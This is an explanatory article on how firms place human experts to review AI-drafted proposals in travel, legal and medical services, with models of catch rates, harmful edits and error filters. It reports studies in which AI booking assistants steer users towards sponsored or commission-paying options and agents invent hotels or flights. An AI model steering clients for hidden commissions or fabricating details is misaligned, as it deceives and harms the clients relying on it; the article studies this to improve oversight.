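# Human expert review of AI-drafted proposals in high-trust services, and where the human should sit

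## How the hybrid workflow works and where a human can be placed

Many firms that sell expert advice now use an AI system, usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model, to question the client and write a proposal. A human expert then reads the proposal, corrects it and sends it. Travel designers, financial advisers, lawyers, clinics and recruiters increasingly work this way.

Intake is the stage at which the firm gathers the client's needs, preferences and constraints. The draft is the plan, advice or message that the AI writes from the intake, before an expert has approved it. Sign-off, the form of human review most people picture, is an expert's approval of each draft before the client sees it. There are five other points where a firm can put its expert, and the choice determines which mistakes the expert can find.

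### One family's trip, from enquiry to proposal

A family asks a travel firm for two weeks in Italy in June, for about £9,000. The travellers are two parents, a seven-year-old with a nut allergy and a grandmother who walks with a stick. The firm's chatbot immediately asks for exact dates, whether the budget includes flights, how far the grandmother can walk and how severe the allergy is. It uses the answers to write a brief, a page of requirements such as a lift or a ground-floor room in every hotel and no more than two hours on a train.

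The software then searches the firm's suppliers for flights, rooms, trains and activities, and arranges them into a day-by-day itinerary with a price for each item. On Monday morning a travel designer opens the file. The Florence hotel has a lift, but the designer knows that six steps lead up to its front door, so she replaces the hotel. She also drops a walking tour that would have kept the grandmother on her feet for three hours, checks the new total and sends the proposal.

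The brief needs more careful checking than it usually gets, because its errors carry through to every later step, and some of them come from the client. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, built travel requests in which a simulated client would happily accept something the request ruled out, such as a lower-rated restaurant with much cheaper meals. When they added that trade-off to the brief, the same planning software found an acceptable trip in 55% of cases instead of 12%. Asking questions was a poor way to uncover such trade-offs, since people rarely know them before they see the options. Showing the client concrete plans worked better, improving the match between the brief and the acceptable trips by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale for the same number of exchanges. The clients were simulated, but a panel of 20 people sided with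 them in 11 of 12 scenarios and tied in the last. A travel firm could apply this cheaply by having the chatbot show the family two or three rough trips before it writes the brief.

A trip may also need changes after the designer has approved it. Suppose the new Florence hotel sells out on Tuesday. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a study of such disruptions, notes that replacing one booking may force changes elsewhere, while generating a new itinerary can discard arrangements that were still good. Either way the family gets a new draft, and it goes unchecked if the firm's designers read only the first version.

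### Why the family has to take the proposal on trust

Economists call purchases of this kind credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes a credence good as one whose buyer can feel the benefit afterwards but cannot judge whether it was the type or quality they needed, while the seller, who made the diagnosis, can. Wine is different because buyers can judge it once they have drunk it. A credence service is a service whose quality the client cannot easily judge, even after receiving it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) counts doctors, lawyers and financial advisers among the sellers.

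Clients can judge some qualities of a holiday once they have experienced it, but must take others, called credence qualities, on trust. A family will know whether the beds were comfortable, but not whether the designer passed over a better hotel at the same price, or whether the kitchen that fed their son understood his allergy or was just lucky. Pensions, contracts and medical treatment are even harder for clients to judge, so they depend more on whoever checks the work.

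Dulleck and colleagues list three ways for a seller to exploit this position: supply too little, supply too much, or charge for something the buyer never got. In their experiment with 936 participants, the remedy that mattered was liability, a rule that sellers must supply something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Reputation had little effect, as did letting buyers verify what they had received. This should concern a firm that expects clients to spot its AI's mistakes. An itemised itinerary similarly lets the family see what they are buying, but doesn't help them tell whether it is what they need.

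Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran similar markets with language models as the experts and found that, without liability, people were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. A named designer who takes responsibility for the trip partly addresses that reluctance.

### What firms hope to gain

The commercial case for the hybrid workflow is that it saves expert time and makes the service faster and more consistent, but most of the people who make this case have something to sell. L.E.K. Consulting's *In the Age of AI, Travel Agents and Guided Tours* (2026) recommends using AI tools for simple requests so that advisers have more time for high-value clients, and reports that 85% of US consumers would keep their travel agent even if they used AI tools themselves. Champness, who founded a company that sells an AI research tool to travel agents, argues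 in *The future of travel search is hybrid* that clients who spend up to £10,000 a head want to talk to a person, and that AI should do that person's research. Neither source measures the time saved.

Zagorščak (2026), co-founder of a web agency, writes in *Drafting Sales Proposals With AI?* that an offer used to take three to five business days and that AI now produces a structured draft in a few hours. These figures come from one firm, and the second covers only drafting. He spends most of the article doubting that the time saving extends to the whole job, because the senior staff who used to make the estimates still have to check them.

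Avvoka sells software that assembles contracts from clauses lawyers have already approved. Its *What is human-in-the-loop in legal drafting* presents consistency as the selling point, promising that every document will follow the firm's settled positions. It also says that checking AI-written text often takes longer than producing it. Avvoka has a commercial interest in that claim, but any estimate of the time a hybrid workflow saves should still include the reviewer's hours.

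### Six places for the human

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts these designs by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is a gate if no output takes effect until they act, and a switch if the process runs by itself but they can change its course. The paper also distinguishes people who step in live from those who review afterwards and those who set limits in advance.

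The earliest place for a human is before any client arrives, when experts write the rules and approve the content the AI will use. They decide which hotels it may offer, the shortest safe flight connection, the exact wording on allergies, and which subjects it must avoid. They don't see individual clients or drafts, but each change they make affects every later proposal. Avvoka wants lawyers to work at this stage, writing templates and decision trees so that reviewers have little left to find. This is plausible for contracts because they are repetitive. Family holidays vary much more, and nobody writes a rule for a detail like the six steps outside one hotel in Florence.

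A human can also take over the live conversation. This person follows the chat as it happens and can ask a question the AI missed before a wrong answer gets into the brief. It is hard to know when to step in. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes a mock rulebook for a travel agency under which the AI agent hands over to a human only if it cannot handle the request. This rule depends on the agent correctly identifying which requests it cannot handle. Yet in *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark of travel conversations, agents still made mistakes about whether to plan, ask a question or report that a trip was impossible. Fixed triggers look safer, such as certain words (allergy, wheelchair, pregnant) or a button that lets the client call for a person.

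At sign-off the designer sees the finished draft and any other information on the screen. She can change or reject any of the draft, and no proposal goes out without her approval. This is formally the strongest position for a human, but Baum and Laux point out that someone who must approve everything, and does so routinely, provides no real oversight. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Good presentation may make this worse. Zagorščak complains that a neatly formatted AI estimate hides guesses that everyone would have recognised as such in the old, rougher process. Whether sign-off improves proposals overall depends on the catch rate (the share of faulty drafts whose fault the reviewer finds and corrects) and on how often the reviewer makes a sound draft worse.

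Exception review saves most of that labour. The expert sees only the drafts that a rule or a model has flagged, and has the same powers over them as at sign-off. The rest go straight to the client. A sensible rule would flag the family's draft because of the allergy and the grandmother's walking. However, the expert cannot correct anything in the drafts that the filter lets through, and a tidy draft with one wrong assumption contains very little that a filter could detect.

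In a sampling audit, reviewers check a share of proposals after they have gone out. They can correct the rules and instructions used for later drafts, but they can do little except telephone a family that already has its itinerary. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did comparable work for three months, reading anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors could comment on the assistant's answers, but their comments led to only one update of the system. They found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their effort changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating. A travel firm could use a similar filter, but it should also select some proposals at random, because it cannot use hand-picked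 cases to estimate the residual error rate, which is the share of proposals still faulty when they reach the client.

The last design reverses the roles. The designer talks to the family and writes the itinerary, and the AI checks it as a second reader. The AI lists possible faults, and she decides which to act on, remembering what the family told her in their own words. Baum and Laux ask of any such pairing whether the human could have reached the same judgement without the machine. Here she has already done so before the AI checks her work, whereas a designer who starts from a finished draft may know the family only as the AI described them. But she still does all the writing, so the firm saves little of her time.

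These positions work well together. For example, a firm might set its hotel list in advance, require sign-off for any trip with a medical need, and audit one in twenty of the other trips.

### How often the drafts fail

For travel, the most informative current measure is *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). It tested 15 AI agents on 800 trip requests, set in an invented but consistent world of 375 cities and about 212,000 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. Of the 800 requests, 533 had a solution, and for each of these the researchers had an itinerary that passed every check. An agent's plan counted only if every item existed, every journey fitted into the time available, the total stayed within budget and the bookings suited the kind of traveller. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced such a plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, the runner-up for 17.1% and the median agent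 for 6.6%.

Even the strongest agent tested produced a draft that needed correction more often than not. The breakdown by type of error is more useful to a reviewer than the overall failure rate. GPT-5.6 failed to meet unstated needs that follow from who is travelling, such as facilities for elderly or disabled guests, on 53.7% of the trips that involved any. Its next most common failure, at 13.3%, was planning a same-day journey that nobody could make in time. It invented details such as flights or hotels in only about 5% of its answers, compared with 40% for the worst agent. A designer who checks that hotels exist is therefore looking for one of the rarer faults, at least with a strong model.

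Prices in TREK never change, so the test cannot measure the errors that stale prices could cause at a real firm. The agents also could not question the traveller, so a good intake might prevent some of the failures in the largest group. It would not prevent all of them, because the agents in *Trip+* often lost track of earlier needs as the conversation went on. Qi and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's Claude models, and models released since July may do better.

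Other tests from 2026 also show that a complete, workable plan is much harder to produce than any one part of it. In *WorldTravel* (2026), which covers 150 scenarios in five European cities, the best model, GPT-5.2, produced a feasible plan 32.67% of the time, and results worsened markedly at around ten constraints. The family's trip has about that many, not counting museum opening hours. In *LiveGeo* (November 2026), two of Google's Gemini models scored 97.1% on judging whether a trip was possible, but passed most of the checks on the route itself only about a fifth of the time. These percentages don't apply to wills or investment plans, but the ranking of faults might, since a lawyer's client also leaves a great deal unsaid.

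### What can be wrong, and who could catch it

Six kinds of fault account for most of what a reviewer is there to find.

| Fault in the draft | In the family's case | Where a human could catch it | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A hotel that does not exist | Rules set beforehand; sign-off | The supplier's record for each item |
| Stale price or availability | A room that sold out overnight | Sign-off, just before sending | A fresh supplier check and the time of the last one |
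| Missed constraint | Restaurants chosen without regard to the nut allergy | Sign-off; exception review; AI second reader | The client's own words beside the draft |
| Unsuitable advice | A steep hill town for the grandmother | Live takeover; sign-off; human writes first | The client's circumstances, and knowledge of the place |
| Advice that only a licensed person may give | Which insurance policy to buy for a heart condition | Rules set beforehand; live takeover | A flag on the subject, and a licensed colleague to pass it to |
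| Steering towards what pays the firm | The hotel with the highest commission | Sampling audit; sign-off | The rejected options, with prices and commissions |

Software can deal with much of the first two rows. Limiting the AI to items with a live supplier record keeps invented hotels out of the draft, and an automatic check when the proposal is sent will find most rooms that have sold out. The designer's attention is better spent on the later rows.

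Missed constraints are hard to catch when the brief also omits them. If the AI drops the allergy while summarising the chat, a designer who compares the draft with the brief will find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, she needs the conversation itself, or at least the passages in which the family stated a limit. An AI second reader will also miss it if the firm gives it only the brief.

Unsuitable advice meets every stated requirement but is still wrong for the particular client. To catch it, a reviewer needs knowledge that is in neither the file nor the database. For example, *Intermediaries as quality assessors* (2008) showed that official star ratings are noisy measures of hotel quality and that tour operators' own ratings are better. Knowledge about the client can be just as hard to get from a file. The *Collective Commentary about the New Package Travel Directive* discusses a remark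 by Lord Justice Kerr that a consumer might in some circumstances rely on the travel agent's knowledge of their physical condition, for example when they come into the shop in a wheelchair. A chat window doesn't show the client's physical condition, so unless the AI asks or a person joins the conversation, the designer won't know about it at sign-off.

Skill alone does not authorise a reviewer to approve licensed advice. A travel designer may know which insurance policy covers a heart condition but lack the authority to recommend it, and her signature may make her or the firm answerable for the recommendation. It is better to keep the AI off the subject and route the question to someone qualified. In law, medicine and finance, the whole draft can be licensed advice, so the person who signs it off has to hold the licence.

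Steering is the hardest fault to see in a single proposal. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an experiment in which a booking assistant, told that certain airlines were sponsors, had to choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one at $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. A firm could easily attach such a table to every draft, which would also give the designer something to check. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, tested for steering by showing simulated travellers the same package twice, once with a plain description and once with a message from an AI that had been given the commission details. The AI's message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, though the models were small and Liu had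 picked borderline cases where a small influence could change the decision. Liu also cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people in total. Participants picked sponsored e-books 61.2% of the time through an AI assistant and 22.4% through ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering.

A human reviewer does not guarantee protection against steering, because people steer clients too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an undercover study in India in which life-insurance agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time and commonly favoured products that paid them more. A designer who earns a commission on the expensive hotel likewise has a reason to leave it in the itinerary. Because the choice can look like a matter of taste until it recurs across many itineraries, the person best placed to notice is an auditor who reads many proposals and earns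 nothing from any of them.

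## What theory predicts about when review helps

A firm adds sign-off so that fewer faulty proposals reach its clients. Whether this works depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of drafts that are faulty before review, c the catch rate, and d the share of sound drafts that the reviewer makes worse with a harmful edit.

A faulty proposal can reach the client in two ways. The draft was faulty and the reviewer missed the fault, which happens in a share p(1 − c) of all cases, or the draft was sound and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens in a share (1 − p)d. Adding them gives:

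residual error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)d

Without review, the fault rate would be p. Review helps only if it removes more faults than it adds, which means pc > (1 − p)d, or equivalently p > d/(c + d).

Suppose, for illustration, that a travel designer corrects 35% of faulty drafts and spoils 2% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, she corrects 35, misses 65 and spoils 18 of the 900 sound ones, so clients receive 83 faulty proposals (8.3%) instead of 100. If better software cuts the number of faulty drafts to 20, she corrects 7 and spoils about 20 sound ones, so clients receive about 33 faulty proposals (3.3%) instead of 20. At these rates, her review reduces the number of faulty proposals only when more than about 5.4% of drafts (0.02/0.37) are faulty. Researchers measure real catch rates by planting errors in drafts.

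Harmful edits produce this result, and formal models often leave them out. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, for example, Yin, Su and Li (2026) write the final error rate as the AI's error rate multiplied by the chance that the human misses the error. Their model sets d to zero, so review can waste money but cannot make a proposal worse. Yet when drafts are good, d matters more than c. At p = 2%, a designer who caught every fault but spoiled 2% of sound drafts would leave 1.96% of proposals faulty, almost the same as with no review. Rerunning the automatic checks after her edits might help clients more than asking her to read more carefully.

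The failure rate for complete travel itineraries is still far above the break-even. The best agent in the TREK benchmark failed on about 54% of the solvable trips. The same designer would cut that to 36%, which is a large improvement but still leaves more than a third of clients with an error in their itinerary.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights every fault equally. If an original fault harms the client ten times as much as a typical harmful edit, then seven corrections outweigh twenty harmful edits, and the break-even falls from 5.4% to about 0.6%. Differences in severity can also make review less useful than the formula predicts. A designer who corrects misspelt hotel names but overlooks a nut allergy has a respectable catch rate, yet the client is still exposed to the most serious fault.

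The formula also treats each draft as having at most one fault. If a draft has three faults and a designer has an independent 35% chance of catching each one, the designer will fully repair the draft only about 4% of the time.

The theory also leaves out liability. Where only licensed people may legally give advice, a firm needs a licensed reviewer's signature whether or not the review reduces errors. Clients may also want a person to be accountable for the trip. These are good reasons to have a reviewer, but they don't show that the reviewer improves the proposals.

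Finally, p and c are fixed in the formula but change in a working firm. If the designer's correction about the six steps in Florence becomes a rule on entrances, it lowers p for every later trip, so review that adds errors this month may still be worthwhile. Skill also changes, and *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. People's skill grows when they deal with cases the AI got wrong and fades when they leave the work to the AI. The rarer the AI's failures, the less each case teaches, and the larger the share of cases people must work on themselves to keep their skill. If skill grows and fades at equal rates, that share is 91% when the AI fails one time in ten and 98% when it fails one time in fifty. Working on that many cases would use up most of the time saved. The shares are lower if checking a correct draft also teaches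 something, though the paradox disappears only if it teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

### A brief look at every draft, or a long look at some

Exception review lets an expert spend longer on each draft by reading fewer of them. An expert with 2,000 minutes for 1,000 drafts can spend two minutes on each, or she can spend ten minutes on each of the 200 that a filter ranks as riskiest and let the other 800 go out unread.

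The comparison needs an assumption about how review time affects the chance of finding a fault. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows from the theory of searching for lost objects and assumes that the chance of finding a fault in V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Under this rule, each additional two minutes gives the same chance of finding a fault that is still there. If two minutes of review catch 35% of faults, ten minutes miss 0.65⁵, or about 12%, and catch 88%, which is about two and a half times as many faults for five times the review time.

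The example also assumes that she spoils 2% of the sound drafts she reads, however long she takes, that no draft has more than one fault, that all faults are equally serious, and that the filter costs nothing to run. The remaining variable is the quality of the filter, meaning the share of all faulty drafts that it puts among the 200.

| Method of review | Faulty proposals sent, if 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty | Faulty proposals sent, if 20 of 1,000 are faulty |
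|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| Two minutes on every draft | 83 | 33 |
| Ten minutes on 200; filter finds 10% of faulty drafts | 95 | 22 |
| Ten minutes on 200; filter finds 20%, no better than chance | 86 | 20 |
| Ten minutes on 200; filter finds 40% | 68 | 17 |
| Ten minutes on 200; filter finds 60% | 50 | 13 |

With 100 faulty drafts, exception review does better once the filter finds more than about 23% of them, barely more than random selection would find. Much of this advantage comes from leaving 800 drafts alone. If the designer never made a harmful edit, the filter would have to find about 40%. If a ten-minute review gave her five times as many chances to spoil a sound draft, the filter would have to find about 37%. A firm should therefore measure its harmful edits before choosing between the two designs.

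Exception review suits drafts that are already fairly good. If a firm's drafts failed as often as those of TREK's best agent, 538 of the 1,000 would be faulty, and even a perfect filter could send the designer only 200 of them. Clients would receive about 361 faulty proposals, compared with 359 if the designer briefly reviewed every draft.

A poor filter does harm by leaving faulty drafts unreviewed. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed drafts as p(1 − r)/(1 − b), where p is the error rate among all drafts, r is the share of errors the filter finds, and b is the share of drafts reviewed. If p is 10% and b is 20%, a filter that finds 60% of the errors leaves 5% of the unreviewed drafts faulty. A filter that finds only 10% of the errors leaves 11.25% faulty, which is higher than the rate among all drafts. That could happen if the filter flags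 untidy drafts while the errors are in tidy ones.

They also measured how well such filters work, using three small open models that solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. One filter used the probability the model gave to its answer being right, and the other was a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. Reviewing the 5% of answers rated riskiest caught between 8% and 49% of the errors. The low figures are partly due to how common errors were. In one setting 49% of the answers were wrong, so a 5% sample could contain only about a tenth of the errors, and the trained classifier reached that limit. Where only 6% of answers were wrong, the two filters caught 26% and 49% of the errors.

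Those numbers are encouraging, but mathematics answers can be marked right or wrong, and a firm would need a similar set of marked proposals to train a classifier. When Gulati and Wunder moved the classifier to a different set of problems, and changed some technical settings at the same time, it ranked errors less well in all six tests and did worse than the model's own estimate in five. A firm that tuned a filter on Italian family holidays would therefore need to test it again before relying on it for safaris.

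*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-assistance payments, makes a good case for keeping some ordinary review alongside review of the cases the AI flags. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, while combining flagged and ordinary review brought 25. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. A gap remained because the AI could not detect some types of error.

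### Why reviewers may catch less as drafts improve

So far c has stayed the same while p fell, but in practice c may fall too, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that viewers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Cancer screening and airport baggage checks are harder still, because well under 1% of the images contain a target (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

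A lower catch rate doesn't by itself mean more faults get through. In Wolfe's figures, 3.5% of displays held a missed target when targets were common and 0.3% when they were rare. But a lower catch rate makes review less likely to outweigh its harmful edits. With d at 2%, a fall in c from 93% to 70% raises the break-even from 2.1% to 2.8%, just as p is dropping towards it. The catch rate probably also falls in travel or law when faults are rare, but the size of the fall may differ because reading an itinerary is quite different from looking for a shape in a picture.

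Planting known errors in drafts is one possible way to help reviewers catch rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added known targets to a search task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People missed fewer targets, but the benefit applied to whichever target the researchers planted most often. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items resembling that target but did not inspect more items overall. A firm that plants invented hotels in its drafts may therefore train designers to spot invented hotels, so it would do better to plant missed constraints.

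When pay depends on accuracy, careful review also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a firm pays its designer a bonus for each proposal that turns out to be correct. She gets the bonus without checking if the draft was already correct, so the expected reward for extra effort is proportional to p, the share of drafts that are faulty. If that share falls from 10% to 2%, the bonus has to be five times as large to keep her equally careful. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

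Their solution is again to plant errors, this time with a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. Her reward for effort then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, and no longer on p. This works only if she cannot tell planted errors from real ones, and the firm would have to make sure that no planted error reached a client. The theory also assumes that the reviewer cares only about pay. Many professionals care about their clients too, but *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, warns firms against relying on professional norms alone. It also argues that oversight costs less when people can predict where the AI will fail, which is another reason to have a good filter.

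How long a reviewer should spend checking also depends on how often she believes drafts are wrong. Lijo calculates this time for a reviewer who knows the fault rate, assuming that a fault takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to clear up if it escapes. Checking is then worth her time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. She should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% are faulty and about 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of the proposals go out faulty. The AI with fewer faulty drafts therefore saves her time but doesn't improve the quality of the proposals that go out, a pattern that also appears in comparisons of edited and unedited AI work.

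If the reviewer believes that faults are ten times rarer than they are, the result is much worse. When 10% of proposals are faulty, she checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of the proposals go out faulty. Polished writing encourages this mistake. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

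Lijo tested the prediction with an AI model as the reviewer, so the results are weak evidence about people. Of the draft financial briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

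A firm that wants to drop review altogether for one kind of draft needs to check about 352 of those drafts and find no faults to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are faulty.

### Faults that extra reading cannot find

All of this assumes that a more careful reviewer would find the fault. A reviewer who reads only the brief and the itinerary cannot catch a mistake made at intake, such as a nut allergy missing from the brief, however careful she is.

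In the earlier case where 10% of drafts are faulty, suppose that four in ten of those faults began at intake. A designer who reads only the brief catches none of the intake faults and 35% of the others. Her own harmful edits add 1.8 points, so the residual error rate is 9.7%, barely lower than without review. Doubling her time on each draft would lower the rate to 8.3%. Showing her the conversation would do the same if she then caught 35% of the intake faults as well. However long she studies the brief, the rate cannot fall below 5.8%, because the 4 points of intake faults and her harmful edits would remain. A filter that reads only the brief cannot detect the intake faults either, so it will send her the drafts that contain them no more often than chance.

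### Where formal models put the expert

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a method for deciding which cases to automate, which to give to a person, and how much of the AI's assessment to show that person. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true. They show people x, the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement is true, and record how often people then answer correctly. Economists call the resulting curve, V(x), a sufficient statistic because the system's designer needs no other fact about human behaviour. Following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide where V(x) is higher than that probability, and the firm should automate where it is lower.

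The method assumes that the AI's estimates are calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. It also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimated probability, and not on how the system words the estimate or selects the case.

In their online experiment, people beat the AI only when its estimate lay between 0.33 and 0.69. The researchers used this to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them on new participants. People working without the AI's estimates were right 68.9% of the time. People who saw the estimate on every statement scored 72.3%, the AI alone 73.3%, and the best mixture of human and AI decisions 74.9%. Hiding the estimate from people on the uncertain statements lowered accuracy only to 74.7%, so almost all the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI rather than from having them work together on the same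 one.

The policy closest to sign-off, in which a person decided every case with the AI's view on the screen, did slightly worse than the AI alone. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was sure it was true than when it was most uncertain, but the reduced effort did little damage. The policy did worse mainly because participants were overconfident in their own information and overruled correct answers, which are harmful edits in the residual formula.

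Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of replacing the 2024 model with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. The share of statements best left to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The AI alone would score 86.4%, the best mixture 86.7%, and people deciding everything with its help 83.0%. These predictions are based on the behaviour of the original participants, who were amateurs. An itinerary also involves many decisions at once, and in a credence service the firm may never learn which ones were right, so it would struggle to draw the curve. The method is better suited to single checkable questions, such as whether a hotel has step-free access.

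The timing of review is a separate choice. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an AI that builds something in stages while a person can make only a few checks. They assume that the AI drifts further from what the person wants with every stage since the last check, in the same pattern after each check. Each check removes a fixed proportion of the error that has built up since the previous one, and later checks take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the gaps between checks should never get shorter as the work proceeds, so more of the checks come early. If the effort of reading rises fast enough, all the checks belong at the very start. If reading takes no effort, they should be almost evenly spaced.

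In Luo and Ding's model, a single review works better before the end than as a final sign-off. With ten stages, one check that halves the error, and reading that takes almost no effort, their algorithm puts the check at stage seven, because the feedback also guides the three stages that follow. For the family's trip, this suggests reviewing the brief and the route before the software fills in hotels and restaurants. Luo and Ding still recommend a final check in practice, and a firm that worries about allergies should keep one.

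Their experiments support early review less firmly than the theorem does. Language models played the human reviewer and checked the work at three of ten stages. For web pages, early checks (at stages 1, 3 and 6) led to a quality score of 7.74 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for evenly spaced checks, 6.58 for late ones and 4.36 for none. The difference between early and even spacing is within the margin of error. For literature reviews, the three schedules scored about the same, although late checks required much more reading. The theoretical model also assumes that the reviewer knows what the finished work should be. A client or a designer who has talked to the client knows that, but a designer with only the AI's brief may not.

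Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask how much time a person should spend on each AI draft. In their model, a worker with fixed hours sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result. The chance of success is 1 − e^(−αs − t), where s is the size of the AI, α is how well size translates into ability on this kind of task, and t is the time spent on review. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses t to complete as many successful projects as possible.

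If the worker estimates the AI's ability correctly, a larger AI always means more successful projects. If the worker underrates the AI, the number of successful projects still rises, but more slowly. If the worker overrates it by enough, the number can fall as the AI gets larger, even below what the worker would have managed alone, an effect called the scaling paradox.

In an illustrative example, setting up a project takes an hour, and an hour of review fixes 63% of wrong drafts. A designer working alone does best by spending 69 minutes on each project after setup, and produces about 32 good proposals in 100 hours. If she uses an AI that she knows is right 26% of the time, she cuts her review to 41 minutes per project and produces about 37. If she thinks the same AI is right half the time, she stops reviewing and completes 100 projects, but only 26 of the proposals are good.

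Even the well-informed designer gets a smaller share of her projects right with the AI (63%) than she did alone (68%), which the count of good proposals doesn't show. In Qi and Wang's equations, whenever an accurately informed worker still does some review, the worker completes more projects as the AI improves, and a larger share of them fail. In Lijo's model the share of faulty work stays level, because each escaped fault takes ten hours to fix, whereas a failed project in Qi and Wang's model just earns nothing. A travel firm gives its designers much the same reason to hurry if it pays them by the number of trips they send out and doesn't penalize faulty ones.

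## Experiments that plant errors in drafts and count what reviewers catch

A firm cannot work out its catch rate from its own records. If a travel designer corrects 40 faulty drafts in a month, the firm knows about those 40 but not about the faulty ones she approved. Researchers therefore put a known fault into some drafts, leave the others sound, and ask reviewers to work through the whole set. They count the planted errors that reviewers correct to get the catch rate, and they also count the harmful edits reviewers make to the sound drafts.

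A catch rate from these experiments applies only to the kinds of error the researchers planted. Someone who spots most misspellings may spot very few unsuitable recommendations. Researchers also plant many more errors than a good system would make, because with a realistic error rate they would need thousands of drafts. In the main experiments below, between a fifth and just over half of the scored items were wrong. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a firm with good drafts would probably see lower catch rates than these.

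### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

The closest match to sign-off is an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in a hospital system around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician worked through 18 messages like those patients send to their clinic online. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies were faulty, and the physician could edit any reply before "sending" it to the fictitious patient.

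Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the faults. One reply misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two faults were more dangerous. One reply missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

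Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each fault. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. Yet in a survey afterwards, 75% said the drafts were safe to use, 90% said they trusted them and 95% found them helpful.

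Those percentages mean that 13 to 15 physicians left the fault in each faulty reply, including seven to nine who sent the reply unchanged. The other four to eight edited the reply but missed the fault. A firm that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted these reviews as successes.

Physicians missed the misspelt medicine about as often as the child's emergency, which suggests that a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem. For the two emergencies, a lack of information was not the main problem either, because physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message. A travel designer may likewise read the family's own words and still not notice that the draft overlooks an allergy.

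The study is small. If 7 of 20 physicians catch a fault, the true catch rate could be from about 18% to 57%. Four faults are also too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a message. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have made similar mistakes when writing their own replies. No real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made the physicians less careful than usual, although a real inbox also brings interruptions and a queue.

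### Online workers checking one figure at a time

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested many more people on a much narrower task. Their 2,784 participants were online workers in the United States with no particular expertise. Each saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. *Bias in the Loop* has since appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

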